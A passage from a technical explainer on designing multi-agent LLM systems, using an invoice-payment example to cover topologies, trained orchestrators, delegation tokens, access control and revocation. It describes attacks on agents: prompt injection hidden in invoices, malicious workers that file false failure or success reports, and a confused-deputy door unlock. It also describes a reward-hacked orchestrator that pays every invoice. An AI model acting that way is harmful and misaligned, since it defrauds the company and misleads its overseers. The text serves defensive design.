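This confidence does not carry over to other kinds of invoices. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that analyses seasonal trends expertly but reads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000. The registry should therefore keep separate results for typed, scanned, handwritten and foreign-currency invoices. The company has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model, since an update can change the behaviour of the whole system.

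With such a registry, the controller assigns work by filtering the agents in steps. For a handwritten invoice, it selects the readers that have passed the handwriting test, removes those without spare capacity and takes the cheapest one left. If no reader qualifies, the invoice waits or goes to a clerk.

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries will scale, and prefer marketplaces in which agents bid for tasks. Their proposal is for a web-scale economy of agents with many owners. A company that owns 20 worker agents can test them all and has little reason to have them bid.

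### Choosing a topology

The dependency graph shows which results a subtask needs, and the topology determines which agents may send them. The same sequence of five subtasks can run on any of the four common topologies.

- In a chain, each worker passes its result directly to the next. Twenty workers need 19 links.
- In a star, or hub-and-spoke topology, they need 20 links.
- In a tree, the centre might direct four team leaders that each direct four workers. This also takes 20 links, but the centre uses only four of them.
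- In a peer network, or fully connected topology, 20 workers need 190 links.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how chains and peer networks fail in forecasting tasks. In one chain, the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the last agent gave a confident probability anyway. In a group whose members criticised one another's forecasts, the group dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree.

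A star lets the controller check every handoff but creates a bottleneck, which the section on the limits of central control discusses. As the hub, the controller can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled how a false statement travels between agents and found that it reached most of the system quickly through a hub and more slowly among peers. The hub helps only if it checks what it forwards. In the invoice system, the controller forwards only fields that match the schema and have passed the check.

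A tree reduces the load on the centre but adds places where a task can be split badly. Tomašev and colleagues compare the choice to the span of control in human organisations, which is the number of people one manager can supervise. The right number depends on the work, and critical tasks justify more supervision despite the higher cost.

### When one agent does better than many

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of topologies. It tests single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. Each team had roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with, so a team could not win simply by using more computation.

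The table gives the single agent's average score on five of the benchmarks and the relative change when a team replaced it. The independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Star | Peer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
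| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the star lost 19.2% and the independent agents gained 1.7%. The average change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

The dependency graphs explain much of the spread. A financial analysis might need regulatory news, company filings and an assessment of operations, which three agents can study at the same time before a fourth combines the results. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then places the blocks, then crafts the wall. The team in the study assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third was necessary, and the messages between them used tokens that a single agent would have spent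 on the problem.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of them, the direct effect of the number of agents, does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.487). The results also include exceptions on both sides of the threshold. The peer network improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%, while the star did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4% on command-line tasks.

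The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a star reduces this to 4.4 times, but these figures are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues estimated the factor of 17.2 from token use, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a proof that *n* agents with independent errors can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The systems in the study had at most four agents, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The ratio of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

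The star in this study had an orchestrator agent at its centre, so the results don't show how a controller made of ordinary code would perform. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers had derived such scaling rules without involving users. After testing agents that serve users, it concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a multi-agent design. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in application development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total token use continued to rise as the team grew. Low token use also does not mean that the software works.

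A single agent is therefore the better starting point when each step depends closely on the one before, when the agents would all need the same information, or when one agent already does well. For the invoice system, this suggests an alternative: 20 general-purpose workers that each take an invoice from arrival to payment. They would process as many invoices in parallel with fewer handoffs. But each worker would hold all the permissions that the company divided the work to separate, and none of these benchmarks measures the benefit of separating them.

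### Choosing agents and connections during a run

An ordinary invoice and a five-part credit note require different teams of agents, so a controller may need to choose the agents and their topology for each task. It can use written rules, a router trained on past cases, or an orchestrator agent trained for the job.

A useful rule is to try a cheap model first and call an expensive one only if a check fails. On Barrak's programming questions, GPT-4o alone answered 69.3% correctly at a median cost of $0.0009 per question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.2% correctly at $0.0120. If a check caught 80% of GPT-4o's mistakes and passed those questions to Gemini, Gemini would handle about a quarter of the questions, and the combination would get about 94% right for roughly a third of Gemini's cost. This rough estimate assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer and that the questions GPT-4o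 misses are no harder than average for Gemini.

A learned router predicts from the task itself which model will be good enough, which avoids the failed first attempt. *ATOM* (2026) applies the idea to whole topologies. A predictor estimates how complex a query *q* is and sets a budget *B*(*q*). *ATOM* then looks for the set of agents and links *G* with the highest expected success *U*(*G*) among those whose cost *C*(*G*) stays within the budget. In its developers' tests, a few agents were enough for easy tasks, and adding more mainly increased communication overhead. Hard tasks continued to benefit from larger teams.

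Choosing a design for each task can save money. Kim and colleagues cite a system by Zhang and colleagues that searched for a suitable configuration and matched the usual performance at 6% to 45% of the cost. Kim and colleagues' own regression picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 54% for a model that considered only capability. The regression explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at ranking designs than at predicting how well they will do.

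A trained orchestrator agent makes these choices step by step, based on the task, the list of available workers and the results so far. At each step, it can start a worker, give a worker an instruction or finish. *AgentFugue* (2026) mentions a model with such actions, Kimi-K2.5, whose swarm setting has one tool for creating sub-agents and another for assigning tasks to them. Tomašev and colleagues point to an older design from reinforcement learning, a training method that makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. In that design, a manager learns which goals to set for a worker but not how to carry them out.

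For the invoice system, the company could train an orchestrator agent on past disputes that clerks have settled. The agent would handle each case in a simulation, choosing which worker agents to use and in what order. It would receive a reward if the final amount matched the clerk's figure, minus a small penalty for the tokens used. Over thousands of cases, it would learn, for instance, to search a branch's delivery records before writing to a supplier.

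The reward must be chosen carefully. If it counted closed cases, the agent could score well by paying every invoice in full and never asking a supplier anything. Even a good reward measures only the outcome. Reid and colleagues explained in 2026 that training works best where a program can verify the result quickly, and that long-term planning offers no ground truth for whether a plan was the best one. An auditor can test a router on past cases by comparing each prediction with what happened. An orchestrator agent is harder to test, so the controller's checks matter more when a trained model does the planning.

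### Replanning within fixed limits

Any of these choices can turn out wrong during a run. A worker may stop responding, a file may be missing, or the user may change the task. *Kaer* shows how a model can revise a plan while code limits the revisions. Its agents cannot start other agents or write to each other. The orchestrator holds the plan, runs one subtask at a time, and passes every result from one worker to the next.

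If the invoice system handled its disputes this way, the registry could allow a correspondent's output to go to matchers but never to payers, because that output may contain text from a fraudster. The controller would pass the payer only the amount and account from the company's records. If a model's plan sent the supplier's letter straight to a payer, code would reject the plan before anything ran.

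When a matcher finds that the delivery record is missing, it picks the entry for an absent input from the fixed list of reasons. Mallick and colleagues based this list on the failure types of Cemri and colleagues. The matcher may also write a progress report, which only it will see, and only if it retries the subtask.

The planning model then chooses from seven operations to propose a repair. It can rerun a subtask, change its instruction, capabilities or agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which results a subtask receives. Here it adds a search of the branch's delivery records and connects the result to the matching subtask. Code applies the changes to a copy of the plan and tests the copy against the same rules as the original. If the repair needs a capability the user has not allowed for this task, the system asks for permission. Finished subtasks and their results stay unchanged.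 After a fixed number of failures, the task ends without an output.

These limits prevented several kinds of manipulation altogether. On gpt-5.6-sol, a malicious worker never got *Kaer* to drop another agent from the plan or end the task early. With Magentic-One, the undefended orchestrator, it succeeded in 54% and 70% of attempts, respectively.

A worker that must choose its failure report from a fixed list can still make a false report. When a malicious worker claimed to lack a capability, the planner sometimes gave the subtask to the agent the attacker wanted. This attack worked in 23% of attempts on *Kaer* and 91% on Magentic-One. In another attack, a worker skipped its work and reported success. This went unnoticed in 34% of attempts on *Kaer* and in none on Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply.

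The limits also restrict legitimate repairs. On both gpt-5.6 models, *Kaer* solved the same 8 of the 14 test tasks and rarely completed the other 6, most of which needed details that the fixed list leaves out. *Kaer* also runs its subtasks one after another, so the credit note's five comparisons and the final addition would together take 105 seconds instead of 25, however many matchers were free.

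## Granting authority to agents

When the controller assigns a subtask, it must give the worker the authority to carry it out. That authority should cover what the subtask requires and little else, and it must not grow when the worker hands part of the subtask to a sub-agent.

### What a permission contains

Suppose a Dutch furniture maker sends the company three invoices, for 3,000, 1,200 and 800 euros. The largest exceeds the payers' usual limit of $2,000, so a clerk has to approve the batch. The controller then issues a separate permission that lets one payer pay this supplier up to 5,000 euros between 10:00 and 10:10. The payer starts a sub-agent to look up the supplier's bank details and passes on only the right to read them.

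| Field | Controller to payer | Payer to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Payer 3 | Sub-agent 3a |
| For whom | The clerk who approved the batch | The same clerk, through payer 3 |
| Actions | Read bank details, pay | Read bank details |
| Resource | The furniture maker's account | The furniture maker's account |
| Until | 10:10 | 10:02 |
| Amount | 5,000 euros in total | None |
| Passing on | To one further level of agents | Not allowed |

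Each field needs a form that code can compare with a request. "A reasonable amount" would leave the decision to a model.

The resource field often limits an agent more effectively than the list of actions. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance*, a Huawei paper on authorisation for agents, that nobody can list every action an agent might come up with, but an organisation can usually say which documents or accounts the agent may touch. The invoice system has only four kinds of outward effect, so the company can restrict both actions and resources.

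### Permissions under an identity and permissions in a token

The controller can keep a central list of permissions for each agent identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of them, and refusing any agent or key not in the registry. A central service checks each request against the current list, so a change in permissions applies from the next request.

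An entry listing all of payer 3's permissions does not show which job payer 3 is doing. Each worker keeps several invoices open at once, and a general right to pay covers all of them, whether or not a matcher has checked them.

A token, a piece of data that the agent presents with its request, solves this problem by carrying the permission for one job. Many web services use OAuth, a standard in which a user gives consent and an authorisation server issues a token with a scope (what the application may do) and a duration. Ibrahim and Li object that the contents of such a token stay fixed after issue, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens.

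Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. If the payer's token appears in the text its model reads, hidden instructions in an invoice could lead the model to copy the token into a message. The harness should therefore hold the token and attach it to requests. The effect gate can also require proof that the caller has the key of the agent named in the token, so that a stolen token is useless without that key.

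Current agent protocols cover only part of what granting authority requires. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, builds on OAuth. But Tomašev and colleagues found that it gives a caller either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to allow only reading. They also describe AP2, a payment protocol whose signed mandates let an agent spend someone's money up to a set limit. Ibrahim and Li note that South and colleagues have proposed extending OAuth with a delegation token for agents. Reid and colleagues still list agent identity standards as a gap and say that other controls depend on them.

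### How a holder can narrow a token but not widen it

With OAuth token exchange, an agent sends its token to the authorisation server, which issues a narrower one for the sub-agent. With macaroons, the agent can create the narrower token itself, without contacting the server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed them for cloud services, long before language-model agents existed.

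A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Anyone who has the key can calculate the result, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the key. For the furniture maker, the controller starts with a secret key *K*, which only it and the effect gate hold, and calculates:

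- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "supplier is the furniture maker")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time is before 10:10")
- *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "payment is at most 5,000 euros")

The payer receives the identifier, the three caveats and *s*₃. To narrow the token, it adds the caveat "action is reading bank details" and calculates *s*₄ from *s*₃ and the new caveat. The sub-agent receives all four caveats and *s*₄, but not *s*₃. When the sub-agent makes a request, the gate recalculates the chain from *K*, compares the result with *s*₄ and tests the request against every caveat.

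To delete the last caveat, the sub-agent would need the signature *s*₃, which it cannot recover from *s*₄. It can add a caveat that allows payments up to 50,000 euros, but this has no effect because every caveat must hold. Madden (2024) gives the same rule for expiry times, so the earliest one in a token applies. López-Alt (2013) supplied formal security definitions for such schemes in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

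Only a service that holds the key can verify a macaroon, so a bank could not check one that the company issued. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that removes this restriction. Madden counts the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless propose building delegation tokens for agents on macaroons or on Biscuits, a similar format.

Narrowing a token without contacting anyone is useful, but it means that a central controller may not know a sub-agent exists. The controller needs a complete list of agents to stop them all. The Australian Signals Directorate wants every delegation to have an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. Token exchange can produce that record automatically, but it requires one extra request. With macaroons, the gate can enforce this record-keeping by refusing any sub-agent that the payer has not registered.

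### Attenuation along a chain of agents

Attenuation is the rule that authority can only stay equal or shrink as agents pass it on. Let *A*₀ be the set of requests that the controller's permission allows, and *A*ᵢ the set that the permission of the *i*-th agent after it in the chain allows. Attenuation requires

*A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ for every link, and therefore *A*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀.

A caveat *c* guarantees this because the new set is *A*ᵢ ∩ {requests that satisfy *c*}, which contains only requests already in *A*ᵢ.

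In the example, *A*₀ contains both "read the bank details at 10:01" and "pay 3,000 euros at 10:04", while *A*₁ contains only the first. If hidden text in the supplier's record takes over the sub-agent, the sub-agent can misuse the bank details but cannot pay anyone.

When a server issues a new token instead, it has to compare the old and new permissions itself. Amounts and times have an obvious order, but a designer must define one for actions and resources, for instance by recording that the bank details are part of the supplier's file. Ibrahim and Li leave this ordering to whoever writes the policy for each field of work.

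Attenuation applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't prevent two agents from combining their permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind on Android phones, in which one app could read a user's e-mail credentials and another had internet access. In the invoice system, a sub-agent that can read bank details could pass them to a correspondent that can send e-mail, without either agent exceeding its permissions.

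### Why a shared budget needs a counter

Suppose the payer starts two sub-agents to make the payments and gives each a copy of its own permission. Each copy allows up to 5,000 euros in payments, which satisfies attenuation because it grants no more authority than the original. But together the sub-agents can spend 10,000 euros, and the payer can spend another 5,000 itself. With *k* sub-agents, the total is 5,000 × (*k* + 1) euros.

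The macaroon above has this flaw even with a single holder. Its last caveat limits each payment, so the payer could make several payments of 5,000 euros before 10:10, and each would pass. The token proves what the limit is but doesn't record how much the agents have already spent.

The company could split the budget by giving each of the two sub-agents 2,500 euros and leaving the payer nothing. Together, the sub-agents could then spend no more than 5,000 euros, provided that the gate counts each one's spending. But neither could pay the invoice for 3,000 euros, even if none of the budget has been spent.

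A central counter avoids this problem. The gate stores the remaining budget *R*, which starts at 5,000, and treats a request for amount *a* as follows:

1. If *a* > *R*, refuse the payment.
2. Otherwise, reduce *R* by *a* and release the payment.
3. If the payment fails, add *a* back to *R*.

The gate must compare each request with the remaining budget, *R*, and subtract the amount in one indivisible operation. If two requests for 3,000 euros arrive together and the gate reads *R* = 5,000 for both before it subtracts either, it will release 6,000 euros. Every narrowed copy of a macaroon keeps the original identifier, so the gate can charge all the copies to the same counter.

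The payers' ordinary limit of $2,000 per invoice also does not cap their total spending. At three payments a second, they could spend up to $21.6 million an hour, so the company should add an hourly or daily limit on the combined spending of all six payers.

### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission may still be able to ask an agent that has it to act for it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this problem with a case from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers using its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. According to a University of Texas lecture with the same title, the compiler also recorded usage in a billing file, which it could change and customers could not. When a customer named the billing file as the debugging file, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and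 let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the system, and the check did not distinguish between them.

Agents are easier to misuse in this way because they accept requests in ordinary language. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on every device in a company. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack with real agent software. A search agent from an untrusted source sent all the other agents an instruction to unlock the front door, and the agent that controlled the lock did so. The attack also worked when the search agent was not malicious but retrieved content that contained the instruction.

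Suppose the invoice system's workers could write to each other directly and payers had a general right to pay. Hidden text in an invoice could then lead a reader to tell a payer that the invoice was ready to pay. The payment would pass several common checks, because the payer's identity would be genuine, its token would be valid, and the amount would be under its limit. Attenuation wouldn't help either, because the reader's authority would not have grown.

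One check that would catch it requires both the agent making the request and the agent carrying it out to have the permission. This would have protected the billing file. In the invoice system, however, it would also block normal work, because matchers' results lead to payments even though matchers don't have permission to pay anyone.

It is better for each request to carry the authority for the resource it names. At Tymshare, a customer would have supplied a token for the debugging file instead of a file name, and no customer had a token for the billing file. In the invoice system, the controller creates the permission to pay an invoice only after the matcher's result passes its check. A reader can still send the payer a persuasive message, but the payer has no permission to pay the invoice until that check passes.

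This doesn't protect the details of a request that the agent is allowed to make. Ji and colleagues showed this weakness in CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked an agent using CaMeL to give his daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had put a different ID in that message, so the agent gave the wrong person access while following the correct sequence of tool calls. The gate prevents the equivalent fraud in the invoice system by comparing the account in the request with the one on file.

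### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, most of which can be combined. The furniture maker's permission, for example, has a scope, a time limit and a depth limit.

| Type | What it permits | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | An agent with all the rights of the head of accounts |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | Reading one supplier's bank details |
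| Conditional | Use only while a condition holds | Payments only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | Onward delegation through at most *K* links | With *K* = 1, a payer may appoint sub-agents, but they may appoint none |
| Temporal | Use only within a set period | Payments until 10:10 |
| Group | Use only after several people or agents approve | Payments that two of three clerks have approved |

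A depth limit does not restrict how many agents each agent appoints. If every agent appoints ten others, *K* = 2 permits 110 agents below the first, so the controller also needs to limit the total number of agents. Tomašev and colleagues add "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent that is competent to make payments may still be a poor judge of whether another agent is competent to make them.

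Macaroons can support some forms of group approval through third-party caveats, which require fresh proof from another service. Two such caveats would require approval from two particular clerks, since all caveats must hold. Requiring approval from any two of three clerks needs a service that counts the approvals.

Ibrahim and Li enforce delegation by storing it as a graph whose links run from people to agents and from agents to further agents. An agent may open a document only if a chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may open the document, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the document. When someone deletes a link or a time limit passes, the next check fails.

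The paper proves that every access the graph allows satisfies both conditions. This ties each agent to a person with the necessary rights, but it is weaker than attenuation because it does not show that a sub-agent's authority lies within that of the agent that appointed it. The core model also leaves out depth limits and group approval, although the paper explains how to add them.

In tests on artificial data, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. At that speed, the invoice system's 10 outward effects a second would need about 0.07 seconds of checking each second. Some checks took much longer, and in the largest test the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents in the graph.

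### Mandatory access control

The permissions described so far depend partly on agents narrowing their own authority and passing it on. Mandatory access control adds system-wide rules that no agent can change. In SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework built by Ji and colleagues, each tool has labels for what it acts on, the type of action (read, write or execute), how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases have simpler labels.

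SEAgent records how information passes between tools, databases and agents during a task. Before each tool call, it checks this record against its rules. One rule forbids a sensitive tool call if an untrusted agent appears anywhere earlier on the path, so it also covers requests that an untrusted agent sends through a trusted one. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let an unsafe call through.

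Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of attacks that hide instructions in content an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which has 74 tools, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, which has 80 tools, success rates against the unprotected agent ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent again stopped every attack. Both tests used single agents and labels that people had checked. For confused deputies, the only evidence is one case study, the front-door attack, which SEAgent blocked.

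The researchers used API-Bank, a set of 214 harmless tasks, to test how much the protection reduced performance. They measured the share of tool calls that matched the correct answer, which is not quite the same as the share of completed tasks. In one version of the test they rewrote each conversation as a single request, and in the other they kept the conversations.

| Tools needed | Single request, without → with SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | Conversation, without → with SEAgent |
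|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% → 74.7% | 0% | 75.8% → 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% → 71.3% | 0% | 74.4% → 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% → 67.9% | 5.1% | 66.7% → 77.8% |

Across all the conversations, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which the paper calls modest, but accuracy on two-tool tasks fell by 24 percentage points. The rules may not be the cause, because SEAgent also clears each agent's context after every round and lets a model choose what to bring back. The paper does not separate errors caused by lost context from those caused by blocked calls. Two-tool tasks also lost some accuracy in the single-request version, which ran without this memory component. SEAgent flagged none of those tasks, so blocking cannot explain that smaller loss.

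Another test used teams of five and nine agents on mortgage and travel tasks. The teams reached slightly more of their goals with SEAgent than without it, but the researchers had switched off the labels and rules because the tools were simulated. It is therefore still unknown how much enforcing the rules hinders a multi-agent system.

Another SEAgent rule denies any consequential action that follows from untrusted external content. Every payment in the invoice system begins with a supplier's document, so this rule would stop them all. SEAgent applies the most specific matching rule first, so the company could add a more specific rule allowing payments whose path includes a check against the order and delivery records.

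### When narrow permissions block useful work

A permission can be as narrow as possible only if whoever grants it knows in advance what the task requires. Ji and colleagues define excess privilege as any action outside the smallest set a task needs, and they concede that this set is often unknown beforehand. For instance, if the ten missing boxes went to another branch, the matcher needs that branch's delivery records, which its permission does not cover.

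The company could have given every matcher standing permission to read every branch's records. Matchers would not have to wait for access, but an attacker whose text took over one matcher could read all of those records. Tomašev and colleagues consider standing permissions suitable for routine work with low stakes and reversible effects. Reading delivery records probably qualifies, but paying suppliers does not.

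Alternatively, the matcher can request access when needed. The controller checks that the invoice has an open difference and that the branch belongs to the company, then grants access to that branch's records for five minutes. It should base the decision on stored records and ignore the matcher's explanation, because a fraudster's letter may have influenced it. The check adds just milliseconds, but it works only for requests that someone foresaw when writing the rules.

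A clerk can decide the remaining cases. Human approval is the most flexible method and by far the slowest. If agents made three payments a second and a clerk needed 30 seconds to approve each one, approving them all would occupy 90 clerks, while approving one in a hundred would occupy about one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without looking.

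The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could decide this could also exempt itself. It suggests requiring approval from several agents when the stakes are moderate, and from a person as well when they are high. As with checks on results, the approving agents should run on different base models.

The guidance also advises starting with little access and widening it in stages. In the invoice system, the company can use the clerks' decisions to choose where to widen it. If clerks approve 200 requests of one kind without a rejection, the company can be about 95% confident, by the same calculation as for the 60 test invoices, that they would reject fewer than 1.5% of similar requests. That may justify a rule that lets the controller grant access to delivery records by itself, but for payments to a new bank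 account, even one wrong approval in a hundred would be too many.

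## Withdrawing authority

A permission can be safe when the controller grants it and become dangerous while the agent is still using it. Revocation withdraws authority that the controller granted earlier. It has to reach every copy of the permission, every place that accepts it, and any action already under way.

### What has to happen in mid-task

In the furniture maker's case, payer 3 may pay up to 5,000 euros between 10:00 and 10:10. Suppose payer 3 has also given a copy of that permission to a second sub-agent, 3b. At 10:05 the supplier calls to say criminals have taken over its bank account, and the clerk withdraws the permission. By then the bank has received the 3,000-euro payment. The gate has approved the 1,200-euro payment but not sent it, and no agent has requested the 800-euro payment.

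The controller first records the withdrawal of a permission in storage that survives a crash, and from then on issues nothing further under that permission. Without this record, a controller that restarted would load the old permission and act on it again.

The controller then looks for copies. Sub-agent 3a needs no attention, because its right to read bank details ended at 10:02. Sub-agent 3b holds a macaroon with the same identifier as the payer's, so the gate can block both by refusing that identifier. If an authorisation server had issued 3b a separate token, the controller would have to find that token in its record of grants.

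Stored approvals must lapse too, because software often checks a permission once and keeps the answer to save time. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes this practice in System R, an IBM research database that checked a user's rights to a table once per transaction. If those rights were later revoked, the change had no effect until the transaction ended. This delay is tolerable if transactions are short, but an agent's task can run for hours.

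The joint guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision when a system checks permissions only at start-up. In its example, a company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access to a customer-support agent's tools. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on its cached approvals, so it can call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents. The guidance recommends checking identity and authorisation centrally for every request.

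Finally, the controller deals with actions in progress. The gate rechecks the 1,200-euro payment just before sending it and cancels it. If the ledger already shows that invoice as paid, the controller must also reverse the entry. The controller can do nothing about the 3,000 euros.

### Why cancelling the task is not enough

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what can survive the usual ways of stopping a task. A remote agent that confirms a cancellation has only accepted the request. Both MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, leave it to the recipient to stop the work. Jobs that a process has queued remain in the queue after the process exits. Revoking a token may leave in place other credentials that the agent obtained with it. A service may also complete operations it had already prepared, because it does not check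 the token again.

One solution gives each source of authority a version number, called an epoch. To revoke authority, the controller raises the number in its own record. Every service that can carry out a protected action then installs a fence, a check that refuses requests with the old number. The controller must also account for any request that a service accepted before its fence was in place.

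Zhu and Wang tested this with simulated services and an action scheduled before the revocation. The action still went ahead in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that raised the number without installing fences. It was blocked in two runs with fences, in one with a restart, and in one where an outdated process attempted it. These runs prove that the gap exists, but they are too few to give much indication of how often it matters in practice.

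The invoice system needs only one fence, because all its outward effects pass through one gate.

### Which delegated permissions should survive

Griffiths and Wade let database users pass their rights on to others, and defined revocation to leave the system as if the withdrawn grant had never happened. Revocation is therefore recursive. If an agent loses a right, so does every agent that got it from that agent, unless they also hold it from an independent source.

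Suppose matcher 2 needs a branch's delivery records for two cases. An accounts clerk grants access for the stationery dispute, and a purchasing clerk grants the same access for the credit note. The matcher passes this access on to two sub-agents.

```
Accounts clerk   --- 10:00 ---+                +--- 10:05 --->  Sub-agent 2a
                              +--> Matcher 2 --+
Purchasing clerk --- 10:10 ---+                +--- 10:15 --->  Sub-agent 2b
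```

At 10:20 the accounts clerk withdraws the grant. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule:

- Matcher 2 keeps the right, because the purchasing clerk also granted it.
- Sub-agent 2a loses it, because without the accounts clerk's grant the matcher would have had nothing to pass on at 10:05.
- Sub-agent 2b keeps it, because the matcher had the purchasing clerk's grant by 10:15.

The algorithm finds the earliest remaining grant to the matcher, made at 10:10, and revokes everything the matcher passed on before then. It repeats the procedure for each agent that loses a grant. The times also prevent two agents from keeping a right only because each granted it to the other. If 2a had passed the right back to the matcher at 10:07 and both clerks had withdrawn their grants, the matcher would still have the grant from 2a. But that grant would be later than the matcher's 10:05 grant to 2a, so the algorithm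 would revoke both.

The original version contained a mistake. System R stored only the earlier of two identical grants, on the assumption that the later one added nothing. Suppose the matcher grants 2a the same right again at 10:15. When the accounts clerk withdraws, the grant of 10:05 is cancelled and 2a loses access. But 2a should have kept the right, because the grant of 10:15 had the purchasing clerk's support. Ronald Fagin corrected this in 1978 by storing every grant separately, and proved that the revised mechanism works correctly. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* describe the basic scheme as essentially unchanged in the databases of their day.

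Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply the problem to AI agents and use a rule without times. Let *G* be the graph of grants and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted source. If someone withdraws grant *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

Under this rule, 2a keeps its access because the chain from the purchasing clerk through the matcher still exists. The two rules therefore give different results for 2a, and neither depends on what 2a is doing. If 2a is working on the stationery dispute, it should stop, even if the matcher has other reasons to read the records.

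Griffiths and Wade proposed labelled grants for such cases. A label ties each onward grant to its source, and withdrawing the source removes the grants that carry its label. In the invoice system, the label can be the case number, so the matcher and 2a lose access for the stationery case while work on the credit note continues. Zhu and Wang add that an agent with a second source of authority may continue its old work only if the system explicitly moves that work to the second source. Otherwise, the agent could keep using the withdrawn authority while appearing to act on the second source.

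Some systems simply cut off an agent and everything below it. To see when this does harm, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent, so this method could disable agents that were still entitled to work. The combinations were not a sample of real deployments, so they don't show how common the problem is.

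Revocation can also stop too few agents. If both clerks withdraw their grants together, a program that processes each withdrawal separately will revoke nothing, because each time matcher 2 still has the other grant. The program must remove both grants from the graph before it works out which agents lose authority. It can also miss sub-agents at another company, because it may not be able to detect them.

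### Suspending an agent without deleting its permissions

Recursive revocation is drastic when the controller only wants to replace or pause a worker. In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) proposed two alternatives. One of these removes a user's right but transfers the grants made with it to whoever revoked it. If matcher 2 crashed, its sub-agents could then finish their work under the controller's authority. This would be a mistake if an attacker had taken over the matcher, because the attacker might have chosen those sub-agents.

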